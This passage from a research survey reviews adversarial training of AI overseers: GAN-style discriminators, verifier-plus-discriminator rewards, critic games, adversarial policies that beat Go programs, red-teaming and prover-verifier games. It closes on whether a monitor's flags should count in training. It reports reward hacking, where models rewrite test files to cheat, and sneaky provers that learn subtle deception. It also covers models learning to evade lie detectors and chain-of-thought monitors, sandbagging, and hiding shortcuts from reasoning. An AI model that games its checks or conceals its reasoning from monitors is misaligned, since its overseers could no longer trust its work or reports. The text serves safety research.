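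Their solution was to stop early. They did ten new runs of 30 steps and used the hidden check to choose a checkpoint from each. On two later months of trading, the chosen checkpoints' errors were on average 17.6% lower than the original model's. Choosing the best of several random changes in the same way made errors 5.3% higher, so selection alone doesn't explain the gain. In the pilot runs, the improvement was 19.4% on the data used for choosing and 17.5% on new data, which is a mild winner's curse.

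The average hid one large failure, a 34% increase in the error in the spread (the gap between the best buying and selling prices). The discriminator received the stream of messages but not the book of standing orders that determines the spread, so its input contained only indirect evidence of this error.

In another test, the discriminator scored sequences using the generator's own internal representation. Errors then tended to be larger when rewards were higher. Yet the checkpoints chosen by the hidden check were on average 21.4% better than the original model, compared with 17.5% when the discriminator read the raw messages. The gains were less reliable, ranging from 11.5% to 28.2%, but with a good hidden check, even an easily exploited discriminator was useful.

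Adversarial training can also help when the discriminator stays well above chance. In *Improving Synthetic Data Generation for Argument Mining via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to write texts with their claims, premises and other parts labelled. The discriminator had to pick the one real example out of four, so guessing would give 25%. On medical abstracts, its accuracy at the start of the three rounds was 55%, 63% and 67%, and retraining raised it to 80%, 86% and 88%. The generated texts were still useful for training a separate model to analyse arguments, which scored 61.7 out of 100 with them and 56.9 without.

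When the researchers in the same study stopped updating the discriminator, the separate model scored 59.9 on the medical abstracts, an improvement of about three fifths of the full gain. The improvement was only a quarter of the full gain on one other dataset and a third on another.

### Adding a verifier

A discriminator rewards answers for resembling the examples, whether or not the answers are correct. Damani and colleagues therefore combined a discriminator with a verifier in a method called VARL. If an answer passes the verifier, its reward is the discriminator's probability that it came from the example set. If it fails, its reward is 0.

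One test of this was fixing bugs in programs, with patches written by people as the examples. Training on the verifier alone taught the model to rewrite whole programs, despite instructions in the prompt not to. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as high as with the verifier alone, while keeping edits about as small as human ones. With the discriminator alone, the model learned to make small edits but fixed no more bugs than before. The discriminator could have learned to spot broken patches, since the human ones worked, but edit size seems to have been much easier for it to learn.

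Another experiment used arithmetic puzzles with a flawed verifier. The model could solve the puzzle or rewrite the file that tested its solution, and either earned full marks. Training on the verifier alone led to cheating in more than 96% of answers, even with a KL penalty. With VARL, cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to about 1%, while true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Damani and colleagues suspect that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to recognise it as the model's work.

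The formula for the best discriminator only partly fits this. Another model had written the example solutions, and 10% of them cheated. If a share h of the generator's passing answers cheat, the best discriminator scores a cheating answer at 0.1/(0.1 + h).

| Share of passing answers that cheat | Best score for cheating | Best score for honest work |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
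| 1% | 0.91 | 0.48 |

An ideal discriminator would discourage frequent cheating but reward rare cheating, which would push the cheating rate towards 10% instead of 1%. The real discriminator did better than the ideal one would have, possibly because of replay. Half of the generated answers it trained on were recent, and the other half came from a sample of all passing answers so far, so old cheats stayed in the training data after the generator had mostly stopped producing them.

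VARL has other protections against the usual GAN failures. The discriminator trains alone for the first 20 steps. After that, it updates only when its accuracy on the newest answers is below 80%, so that it doesn't get too far ahead. It trains only on answers that passed the verifier, because its score has no effect on the others. For stories, it reads short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead of the full text, which removed the incentive to rely on length. Damani and colleagues say these measures reduced the instability but did not eliminate it.

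Multiplying the two rewards mattered for the puzzles. With adding, a detected cheat would still earn nearly 1 from the verifier, whereas multiplying brings its reward close to 0. In bug fixing, adding the rewards worked about as well.

### Making the critic prove its claim

Looking for actual faults is closer to what an overseer does. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, trained a critic to name one thing that is probably wrong with an answer, such as a date in a biography. An external validator then checks that one claim, here against Wikipedia. If the critic is right, it earns 1 and the generator earns 0. Otherwise the generator earns 1 and the critic 0. In symbols, the generator $\pi^g$ and critic $\pi^c$ play

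$$\max_{\pi^g}\min_{\pi^c}\; \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,c)\right]$$

where s is the request, a the answer, c the point the critic chooses to check, and R is 1 if the answer passes on that point. A perfect critic would find an error whenever there was one, so the generator could earn a reward only with a faultless answer.

This game rules out two problems from earlier sections. The critic gets no reward for inventing a fault, because the validator rejects it. The two rewards always add up to 1, so the players can't raise both by acting together.

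Training both sides also requires fewer checks. When Qwen3-8B wrote eight-sentence biographies, this method raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9% with about 77,000 checks. Training that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed 439,000. Accuracy dipped slightly at first, while the critic was still bad at finding errors.

Wu and colleagues also varied the critic and the validator, using a smaller generator.

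| Training | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Validator gives random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |

The frozen critic seems to have worked slightly better, but partly because the generator stated less. With the trained critic, the generator stated more correct facts than before training. When the validator's verdicts were random, the same game left the generator slightly worse than it began, which shows that the contest alone does not make it more truthful.

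The weak point is now the validator. Suppose a biography mentions a true but obscure award that Wikipedia leaves out. If the validator counts the award as false, the critic can earn rewards by finding such facts, and the generator learns to omit them. The final accuracy scores would not show this, because they come from the same kind of check against Wikipedia.

Wu and colleagues' programming experiments had separate tests. Over three rounds, the share of a frozen critic's test cases that exposed real bugs fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while a trained critic's stayed above 39%. But the finished generators differed by only about two of the 164 problems in the HumanEval benchmark. The generator solved 91.5% of them before training, 92.1% after training with the frozen critic and 93.3% after training with the trained one.

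### A critic that adapts without an opponent

Writing tasks have no validator to settle disagreements between a critic and a writer. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) trains the two to help each other rather than compete. The critic comments on a draft, the writer revises it, and a frozen judge, gpt-oss-120B, scores the exchange from 1 to 10. A high score requires the comment to identify a real weakness, the writer to follow the comment, and the targeted part of the draft to improve. The writer then trains to prefer its better revisions to its first drafts, and the critic trains again with the improved writer.

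Three such rounds raised Qwen3-8B's score on WritingBench, a test of writing quality, from 72.3 to 76.7. With a critic trained only once, on the original writer, the score reached 76.0. When people compared the results, repeated training won on 36 prompts, lost on 5 and tied on 8.

The critic's comments seemed to contain useful advice. Before the writer had any training, revising with these comments raised its score by 2.8 points. Revising without a comment raised it by 1.0 point, and revising with a comment meant for a different draft raised it by 0.6.

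The method trains two models together but otherwise has little of a GAN's structure, because both models benefit when the judge approves. They could therefore learn to exploit a flaw in the judge together, with the critic recommending whatever the judge rewards and the writer supplying it. Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 of the exchanges, and it agreed with the original judge on the best of four comments for 89.5% of prompts. This makes it less likely that the scores reflect a quirk of one judge, but the two judges could share a flaw. The human preferences are better evidence, though they come from 50 prompts and a short training run.

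### Does the analogy hold?

The argument from GANs for training an overseer against its generator is that the overseer will close each loophole as the generator finds it, until the generator has none left to exploit and has to do good work. This argument holds only if the overseer resembles a GAN discriminator in several ways, and overseers often don't.

The training program can label every picture correctly for a discriminator, because it knows which ones it generated. An overseer has to learn whether an answer is right, so the answers have to be checked before they can be labeled. RLAC gets its labels from Wikipedia or from running code, and its random-verdict experiment shows what happens without them. For a long research report, there may be no such source. A developer could still train an overseer to tell human reports from generated ones, with perfect labels, but that wouldn't teach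 it whether a report is right.

The second difference is between looking real and being good. For a picture of a face, these are nearly the same. They differ when the examples contain faults, such as the cheating solutions to the arithmetic puzzles, and also when the generator is better than its examples. Suppose a valid method of proof appears in 0.1% of human proofs, but is so useful to the generator that it appears in 10% of the generator's proofs. The best discriminator gives that method a score of 0.001/(0.001 + 0.1), or about 0.01, while a method equally common in both gets 0.5. VARL would reward a proof using the more familiar method fifty times as much, even though both proofs are correct. Hiding the method from the discriminator and showing it only the style would avoid this, but then someone has to decide in advance which features should look human.

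GAN training ideally ends with the discriminator at chance, because the generator's samples have the same distribution as the real data and there is nothing left to correct. If a generator learns to write wrong answers that a judge accepts as often as right ones, the judge is also at chance, but the errors remain and its verdicts no longer provide a signal for correcting them.

Even in a GAN, a discriminator performing at chance doesn't prove that the generator's output matches the real data. A discriminator that ignores colour could only guess between colour photographs and perfect grey copies of them. Bismuth and colleagues could treat an AUROC of 0.51 as a good sign only because the hidden check was near its best at about the same time.

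GANs also set the two models' rewards directly against each other. RLAC does the same, but many overseers' rewards aren't opposed to the generator's. If the overseer is rewarded for confident or easily confirmed verdicts, the generator may be able to help it earn that reward, as with the blank programs that a verifier could easily mark as wrong. We can learn little about that situation from results about opposed players. CycleGAN's hidden messages, for example, arose between two networks that training rewarded for the same reconstruction.

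The warnings about instability apply to AI overseers better than the promise of a good end state does, but the exact mathematics doesn't carry over. In a GAN, the generator gets a gradient from the discriminator that shows how to change every pixel, while a language model usually gets one score for a whole answer. The xy formula therefore can't predict how quickly an overseer and a language model would drift apart. But the swings in story length and the turn in the trading runs both happened without such gradients, so the problem can occur without them.

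Some remedies for GANs also apply to AI overseers. Replay should help any overseer that might forget how to catch old tricks, and limiting an overseer's updates can keep it from rejecting everything. The steepness penalty is harder to apply, because text has no natural equivalent of a small change in a pixel's value. None of these remedies supplies missing labels, and training can be stable and still settle on wrong answers.

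Because a discriminator learns from the generator's output as a whole, it can also respond to a feature that is harmless in one answer but far too common overall. When Damani and colleagues trained a story generator against an ordinary language-model judge, more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human ones. There is no reason for a judge to mark down a single story for being ominous. Developers could borrow the discriminator's ability by building an overseer that compares whole batches with human work, which could detect the pattern without a quality label for any single story.

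## Adversarial policies, red-teaming and prover-verifier games

Training an overseer alongside its generator exposes it only to the tricks that generator tries. A harsher test is to train a model solely to beat the overseer. Researchers have taken this approach furthest in games, where the rules determine who wins.

An adversarial policy is a strategy trained to beat one particular opponent by exploiting its weaknesses. An adversarial example, by contrast, is a single input altered to make a model err, such as a photograph with slightly changed pixels. An adversarial policy can affect what its opponent sees only by making moves that any player could make.

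Reward hacking also exploits weaknesses, but there the developers reward the generator because they want good work, and the exploit is an accident. With an adversarial policy, the exploit is the goal. The training itself can be almost the same. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, describe a game between an adversary and a victim whose weights are fixed. Since the victim doesn't change, the adversary can treat it as part of the environment:

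$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_v), \qquad a_v \sim \pi_v(\cdot \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the state of the game, $a_\alpha$ and $a_v$ are the adversary's and victim's moves, $\pi_v$ is the victim's strategy, and $T$ gives the next state. With $\pi_v$ fixed, training the adversary is an ordinary single-player reinforcement-learning problem. Training a generator against a frozen judge is the same kind of problem, with the judge's verdict in place of the victim's move.

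### Winning by lying down

The victims in this study were simulated robots that had learned contests such as penalty kicks and sumo wrestling. They had practised against older versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million steps and rewarded it only for winning.

In one contest, a runner has to get past a blocker. The usual blocker won 47% of games, while the adversary won 86%. The adversary stayed on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

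To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner. The blinded runner did worse against the usual blocker, losing 78% of games, but it beat the adversary 99% of the time. So the adversary's wins had depended on the runner seeing it. Unusual behavior alone wasn't enough to beat the runner, because blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games.

The attack was less reliable in sumo. A wrestler loses if it falls, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. In 88% of bouts, one victim fell over while trying to tackle it. But the adversaries won only 62% and 45% of bouts against two other victims, less often than ordinary opponents did.

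Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first had before the retraining. The new adversary won by tripping the runner, which they took as a hopeful sign that retraining had closed off attacks that rely on confusion. However, a runner retrained only against the adversary lost its ability to beat the usual blocker, and one retrained against both was still beaten by the usual blocker more often than before.

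### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

These robots were not very good at their sports, so a stronger victim might have been harder to exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search through possible continuations. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position, which helped it predict replies, but it couldn't see the weights.

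A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary exploited this by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass when the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

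They trained another adversary against the patched version. The new adversary led KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. The adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than any human, the adversary won 95.7% of games. Even with ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

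The adversary beats KataGo, which beats the best Go professionals, but loses to amateurs, so no ranking of players by strength can fit all three results.

Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against another program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo. Humans were much better at transferring the idea. A Go expert on the research team studied the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. Others have since used the same idea to beat several leading programs.

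### Attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions of this kind. The adversary then won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023. After more training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against that version, even though KataGo was searching more deeply than before.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2025) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. One alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. Convolutional networks combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that they might learn a local way of judging groups of stones that fails for large groups.

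| Defence | New attack | Positions examined per move by the defender | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on chosen positions (December 2023) | A different trick, involving gifts of stones | 512 | 91% |
| The same program | Ring of stones | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on more positions (May 2024) | Ring of stones | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
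| The same program | Ring, by an adversary from outside the series | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer | Ring of stones | 65,536 | 78% |

After nine rounds, the defended program beat all the earlier adversaries in the series, losing only a few percent of games. The outside adversary then beat it using less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the program. The defence still helped, since this adversary won only 4% of games when the program examined 4,096 positions per move.

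Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. People can easily teach beginners to avoid it, but the programs didn't seem to learn a general rule even from many examples. The transformer lost too, so convolutional networks aren't the only cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is a cause, because a program that plays only against itself rarely explores positions it would avoid.

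*Alpha-Kitten* (2026), a comparison of programs that play a card game, supports this. One training recipe had agents play fixed opponents more often and saved copies of themselves less often. Those agents did best against all four outside opponents, two of which were language models, but finished near the bottom in a playoff against agents from the other recipes.

A program's record against ordinary opponents measures its average performance over the positions those opponents produce. An adversary can steer the game towards the positions that the program evaluates least accurately, even if those positions are rare in ordinary play. Similarly, a judge that is accurate on ordinary answers can fail on answers chosen to exploit its errors.

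Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be an easy case for defenders, since the programs are far better than people, each turn allows a limited set of moves, and the game is adversarial by nature. If so, a language-model judge, which reads open-ended text, should be harder to defend. But the Go results are better evidence of what a deliberate search for weaknesses can find than of what ordinary training will find. The Go adversaries could earn reward only by winning, and honest play would almost never have beaten KataGo. A generator often earns reward for honest work as well as for fooling the judge, so it may never look for the judge's worst mistake.

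Defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power, and in the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. If varied attacks took less computing power to produce, a fuller defence might be possible.

### What red-teaming can prove

Red-teaming means deliberately searching for inputs or strategies that make a system fail. People can do it by hand or automate it by training an adversarial policy.

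One success proves that a flaw exists. How bad the worst flaw is can be expressed as exploitability, the most that any opponent could gain against a fixed strategy beyond what it would get if both sides played perfectly:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi_v) = \max_{\alpha}\, u(\alpha, \pi_v) - u^*$$

Here u is the opponent's average result against the strategy and u* is its result under perfect play. Any trained adversary gives a lower bound on exploitability, because the best possible opponent does at least as well. If an adversary wins 97% of the time in an evenly balanced game, the exploitability is at least 47 percentage points. An adversary that fails gives no upper bound, since a better one may exist.

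Repeating a failed attack gives evidence only about that attack. If an attacker fails in all of n independent attempts, its true success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ when p is roughly 3/n. KataGo's 1,000 straight wins after the passing patch therefore put the old adversary's win rate below 0.3%, but the next adversary won all 1,048 of its games against the same program playing without search.

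*AutoDojo* (2026) automates attacks on AI agents through malicious instructions hidden in text. It emphasises that the attacker moves last and can adapt to whatever defence the developers have deployed. The most robust defences it tested restricted where the data for each of an agent's actions could come from, rather than trying to recognise malicious text.

Training against one kind of attack can still help against others. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained an attacker and a defender together, then tested the defender against methods that adapt to their target. The success rates of two methods that write readable prompts fell from 45.0% and 48.8% against the original model to 7.2% and 10.0% against the trained defender. The success rate of a different type of method fell from 61.6% to 25.3%. The protection seems to have been strongest against attacks that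 resembled the ones in training.

The range of defenders an attacker trains against also matters. In *GPT-Red* (2026), an attacker trained alongside a varied group of defenders. Defenders became robust faster, and ended up more robust, when they faced this attacker rather than frozen attackers. When only the attacker was trained, it mostly improved against the defender it had practised on and did worse against others.

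A red team also has to decide which failures count. In a cooperative two-player game, an adversary can always bring the score to zero by refusing to play, which reveals nothing about its partner. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) restricts the adversary to behaviour that would make sense with some possible partner. One such adversary exposed its partner's reliance on the two players always passing each other clockwise. The partner scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with the adversary.

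### When the attacker fools the judge

In Go, the rules determine whether an attack has worked, but automated red-teaming of language models often relies on a judge. The attacker writes a prompt, the target replies, and the attacker earns a reward if the judge calls the reply harmful. The attacker is therefore also a generator under optimization pressure, and it can earn rewards when the judge makes mistakes.

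Suppose an attacker sends 10,000 prompts to a fairly safe target model, and only ten replies are harmful. The judge flags nine of those and wrongly flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless replies, which makes about 100 false alarms. More than 90% of the attacker's rewards therefore come from prompts that drew harmless replies. Training might teach the attacker to request safety leaflets, because their alarming words can lead the judge to flag them. The measured success rate of its attacks would rise, even though the target had become no more dangerous. If the developers then trained the target to avoid such replies, it would learn to refuse requests for safety leaflets.

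An attacker rewarded for finding failures gains from the judge's false alarms, whereas the usual problem is a generator that gains from false acceptances. Making the judge stricter could therefore reduce false acceptances but increase false alarms. A hidden check on a sample of the reported failures would show how many are real.

Developers can red-team program-based verifiers before training starts by comparing them with a stricter version. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) did this with fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a program many malformed inputs. One deliberately faulty mathematics checker accepted any answer in which the first number was correct, and it passed 83% of the wrong answers. When a simple search kept whichever answers this kind of checker rewarded, the average reward reached 0.97, but only 15% of the answers were correct. With a strict checker,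 the average reward was 0.76 and 76% of the answers were correct.

The strict checker passed none of the wrong answers, but Ray points out that this covers only the answers generated for the test. A widely used tool for checking structured data also got a perfect score, accepting none of 80 faulty inputs. That score is even less informative. The tool couldn't read any of the inputs, so the test didn't measure how well it would catch errors in inputs it could read.

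### Paying a model to fool its overseer

A training run may reveal no reward hacking because the overseer is robust, or because the generator never came across a flaw. One way to tell these apart is to pay the generator for fooling the overseer. This requires a reference overseer that doesn't have the flaw. One reward of this kind is

$$R = R_{\text{flawed}} + \lambda\,(R_{\text{flawed}} - R_{\text{reference}})$$

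where λ sets the size of the incentive. When the two overseers agree, the extra term is zero and the generator has the usual reason to do good work. When they disagree, it gains by pleasing the flawed overseer while failing the reference.

Researchers tried an incentive like this in a simplified version of the party game Codenames. A small language model was given six good words and four bad ones and had to produce a one-word clue. A fixed program then guessed the words in order of their similarity to the clue, stopping at the first bad word. The true score was the number of good words guessed. The flawed overseer estimated this score but left out two of the bad words, so it could fail to count the one that would end the guessing.

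The researchers also tested two ways of helping this overseer. In one, the model had to name the words its clue was meant to suggest, and the overseer judged whether the program would guess them. In the other, a second model also pointed out bad words that might interfere.

| Overseer | True score with the ordinary reward | True score when paid to fool the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 3.29 | 3.29 |
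| Ignores two bad words | 2.78 | 1.73 |
| The same, but the model names its target words | 2.70 | 2.35 |
| The same, with a second model pointing out bad words | 2.95 | 2.87 |

Without help, the flawed overseer lowered its estimate only from 4.22 to 4.00 when the true score fell by more than a third. The second model's criticism removed most of the problem because it pointed out the words the overseer would have skipped. It didn't fix another overseer, which looked at every bad word but underrated how dangerous some of them were.

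Having the model name its target words seemed to help a lot, since the incentive then lowered the true score only to 2.35. But under the same rules, a simple program that sampled clues and kept the one with the highest reward lowered the true score to 1.09. The language model was therefore not a very good attacker, and a developer who had tested the overseer only against it would have thought the overseer much safer than it was.

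This test needs a trustworthy reference, and developers have one mostly for tasks where they could have used it as the overseer. The test is most useful for comparing oversight methods on such tasks before developers rely on those methods elsewhere.

### Making the attacker part of training

A prover-verifier game uses attacks to improve the overseer, and is also meant to make the generator's work easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI developed a version for school mathematics. One language model, the prover, writes solutions, and a smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be correct. The prover has two roles. It should convince the verifier with correct solutions when it plays the helpful prover, and with wrong ones when it plays the sneaky prover.

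The game is meant to produce completeness, which means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them, and soundness, which means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Kirchner and colleagues proved that the ideal game has both properties exactly when it reaches an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the provers respond as well as they can. The verifier therefore needs a strategy that holds up against an attacker who moves last. The proof assumes that the provers can produce any solution, and real training is not guaranteed to find the equilibrium.

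The verifier trains on pairs of solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong, and learns to score the right one higher. To reward the prover, the program takes the verifier's score for each solution and subtracts the average for the batch. Call the result V′. The reward is then

$$R = \begin{cases} +V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution suits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it doesn't} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

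A correct solution suits the helpful role and a wrong one suits the sneaky role.

| Solution | V′ | Helpful prover's reward | Sneaky prover's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, very convincing | 2 | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong, very convincing | 2 | −2 | +2 |
| Wrong, slightly convincing | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Correct, unconvincing | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |

Kirchner and colleagues deliberately put persuasion first, so the helpful prover is penalized less for a slightly convincing wrong solution than for an unconvincing correct one. When they instead gave the same low reward to every solution that didn't suit the prover's role, the verifier didn't become steadily harder to fool. They suspect that the two roles quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

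Each round of training first trains a new verifier on solutions from the starting prover and all provers from earlier rounds, then trains a new prover against that verifier. Both start from their original weights every round, and only the verifier's training examples change. Including the earlier provers' solutions guards against the verifier forgetting old attacks, a problem that also occurs with GAN discriminators.

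### Verifiers, human readers and the legibility tax

To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers only in the sneaky role, using three different rewards. These attackers generally needed more training steps to fool verifiers from later rounds. When the verifier was built with a hundredth of the prover's computing power, no attacker fooled the versions from after the initial round within 8,000 steps. A verifier built with a thousandth remained exploitable by two of the three attacks until round 4.

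Verifiers much smaller than the prover made training unstable. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round, possibly because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out that better training settings would have fixed both problems.

They also asked whether solutions written for a small verifier are easier for people to check. Contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was right. When the researchers trained a prover only to get correct answers, it became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unreadable. The contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately. With the helpful prover, the contractors became faster and more accurate as the rounds went on. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's, and far more of them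 were correct.

The sneaky prover also improved. Its early solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones often had a single subtle error, such as a wrong equation for one sentence of the problem. The contractors caught fewer of its flawed solutions in later rounds, although that comparison came from a pilot study with design flaws. If the result is right, the game makes honest work easier for people to check but also produces a model that is better at deceiving them.

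The helpful prover was less accurate than the one trained only for correctness, a loss called the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put it at about 20 percentage points in the 2024 experiment, with 60% of answers correct instead of 80%.

Their remedy is to divide the prover's work between two models. A solver trains only to get the right answer and then stays fixed. A translator rewrites the solver's solution so that the verifier can check it, but must keep the same answer. A sneaky version of the translator receives the true answer and tries to argue for a different one.

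With small models on school mathematics, the solver got 57.0% of the test problems right and the translator's versions got 56.9%, while a prover trained in the ordinary game got 22.3%. The tax therefore almost disappeared, though dividing the work may not be the only reason. The translator started from a finished solution, while the ordinary prover had no private space to reason before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee acknowledge could have hurt it.

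They didn't test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check. The solutions became shorter and more structured, but that is at best weak evidence that they were easier to check. A translated solution also may not describe how the solver reached its answer. When the solver is wrong, as it was on 43% of the test problems, a faithful translator presents the wrong answer in a tidy form, and the error is caught only if the verifier rejects it.

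### What the method takes for granted

Above all, these games need true labels. Even the sneaky prover can be rewarded only if its answer is known to be wrong. In both experiments, a program supplied the labels by comparing final answers with an answer key. Legal opinions and research plans have no such key, and Kirchner and colleagues expect the method to be less useful where true answers are very hard to collect. A verifier trained on mathematics might still work in other fields, but they trained on only one dataset and didn't test this.

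Even in mathematics, the answer key covers only the final answer, so the verifier may learn to accept bad reasoning that happens to reach the right number.

The attacker used in training must also be at least as capable as any attacker the verifier will meet later. Kirchner and colleagues define soundness only for provers of the same kind as the helpful one, and they say their test attacks are far from complete. A next-generation model might write wrong solutions that the sneaky prover could never have found. A later attacker can also succeed without being stronger overall, as an adversary trained with little compute did when it beat KataGo after nine rounds of defence.

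Finally, making work legible to people this way depends on people struggling with much the same things as a small model. That seemed to hold for hurried contractors reading school mathematics. It may not hold for experts, who know things a small verifier doesn't, or for long arguments in which a person loses track of an early assumption but a model doesn't.

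## Whether a monitor's verdict should count in the training reward

Developers who try to stop a model from cheating can accidentally train it to fool its overseer. Suppose a monitor flags cheating during a training run. If the flags only go into a log, training still rewards every cheat that works, and the model cheats more. If each flag lowers the reward, the model can avoid the penalty by working honestly or by cheating in ways the monitor misses. The reward doesn't distinguish between the two, because neither gets flagged.

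### Keeping the monitor out

Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, argues that developers should train only on a model's final output and never on the tools they use to inspect how it got there. Developers rely on those tools to detect misbehavior, and training on them teaches the model to defeat them.

The argument is mostly about the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning normally shapes this text only indirectly, through the answers the text leads to. The text may therefore reveal things that the reward discourages in the answer, such as an intention to cheat. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers prefer, all else equal, not to train chains of thought to "look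 nice".

Developers can still act on a flag that doesn't affect the reward. They can fix the loophole, or discard the model and train another. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay that leans towards some training of this kind, retells an example by Matt MacDermott about why discarding is different from penalising. A developer has a list of training methods, 90% of which produce misaligned models (ones that don't want what the developer wants). A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. If the developer adds a penalty for failing the test, and the test is easy to get around, the finished model passes but is still only 10% likely to be aligned. If the developer instead throws away each model that fails and tries another method, the first model to pass is aligned with probability

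$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.5$$

Discarding failures keeps the test's error rates as they were, whereas the penalty makes training search for the test's errors.

A penalty might do harm even if it never taught a model to evade the monitor. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* divides the models a training run might produce into aligned ones, deceptive ones that the monitor can detect, and deceptive ones that it can't, with probabilities a, w and s. If the penalty removes the detectable ones and has no other effect, the chance of an undetectable one rises from s to s/(a + s). With made-up values of 60%, 30% and 10%, the penalty raises the chance of an aligned model to 86%, but it also raises the chance of an undetectably deceptive one to 14%.

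The penalty increases that risk unless it raises the ratio of aligned to undetectable models by a factor of at least 1 + w/a, which is 1.5 in this example. Developers could try to estimate the factor by training against some monitors and testing with others. One reply to the post objects that developers don't have enough monitors with unrelated errors to do this.

### Letting the flag count

Supporters of counting the verdict point out that all training optimizes some stand-in for good behaviour. Developers already reward answers that a judge likes, even though judges are easy to fool. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda (2026) sees no basic reason to accept this for a model's behaviour but forbid it for its internal workings, and thinks the answer depends on facts that nobody has established yet. Internal workings might also show things that are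 hard to judge from behaviour, such as whether a model behaved well only because it thought someone was watching.

Leaving known misbehaviour in place has drawbacks too. Another reply to the scheming-monitor post gives the example of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Each case does little harm, but there may be many of them, and developers learn little from seeing the same failure again. If they trained it away, they could rely on the model more for safety research.

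Some experiments suggest that an accurate enough monitor produces better behaviour. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises one by Cundy and Gleave, who used a lie detector to help label a model's training data. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, models trained with GRPO learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. A detector that caught more than about 80%, a stronger KL penalty, or using DPO instead of GRPO could bring lying below 25%.

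The same essay describes a test in which Anthropic trained a model to hide flaws in code. Reasoning helped the model succeed more often against a monitor that read only the code or one that read only the reasoning, but not against both monitors at once. The essay proposes training against some monitors and keeping others for auditing, which works only if the two groups don't share blind spots.

### Google's accidental penalty

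Google found evidence for the first side by accident, in a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for taking shortcuts had been reaching the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open talk of hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

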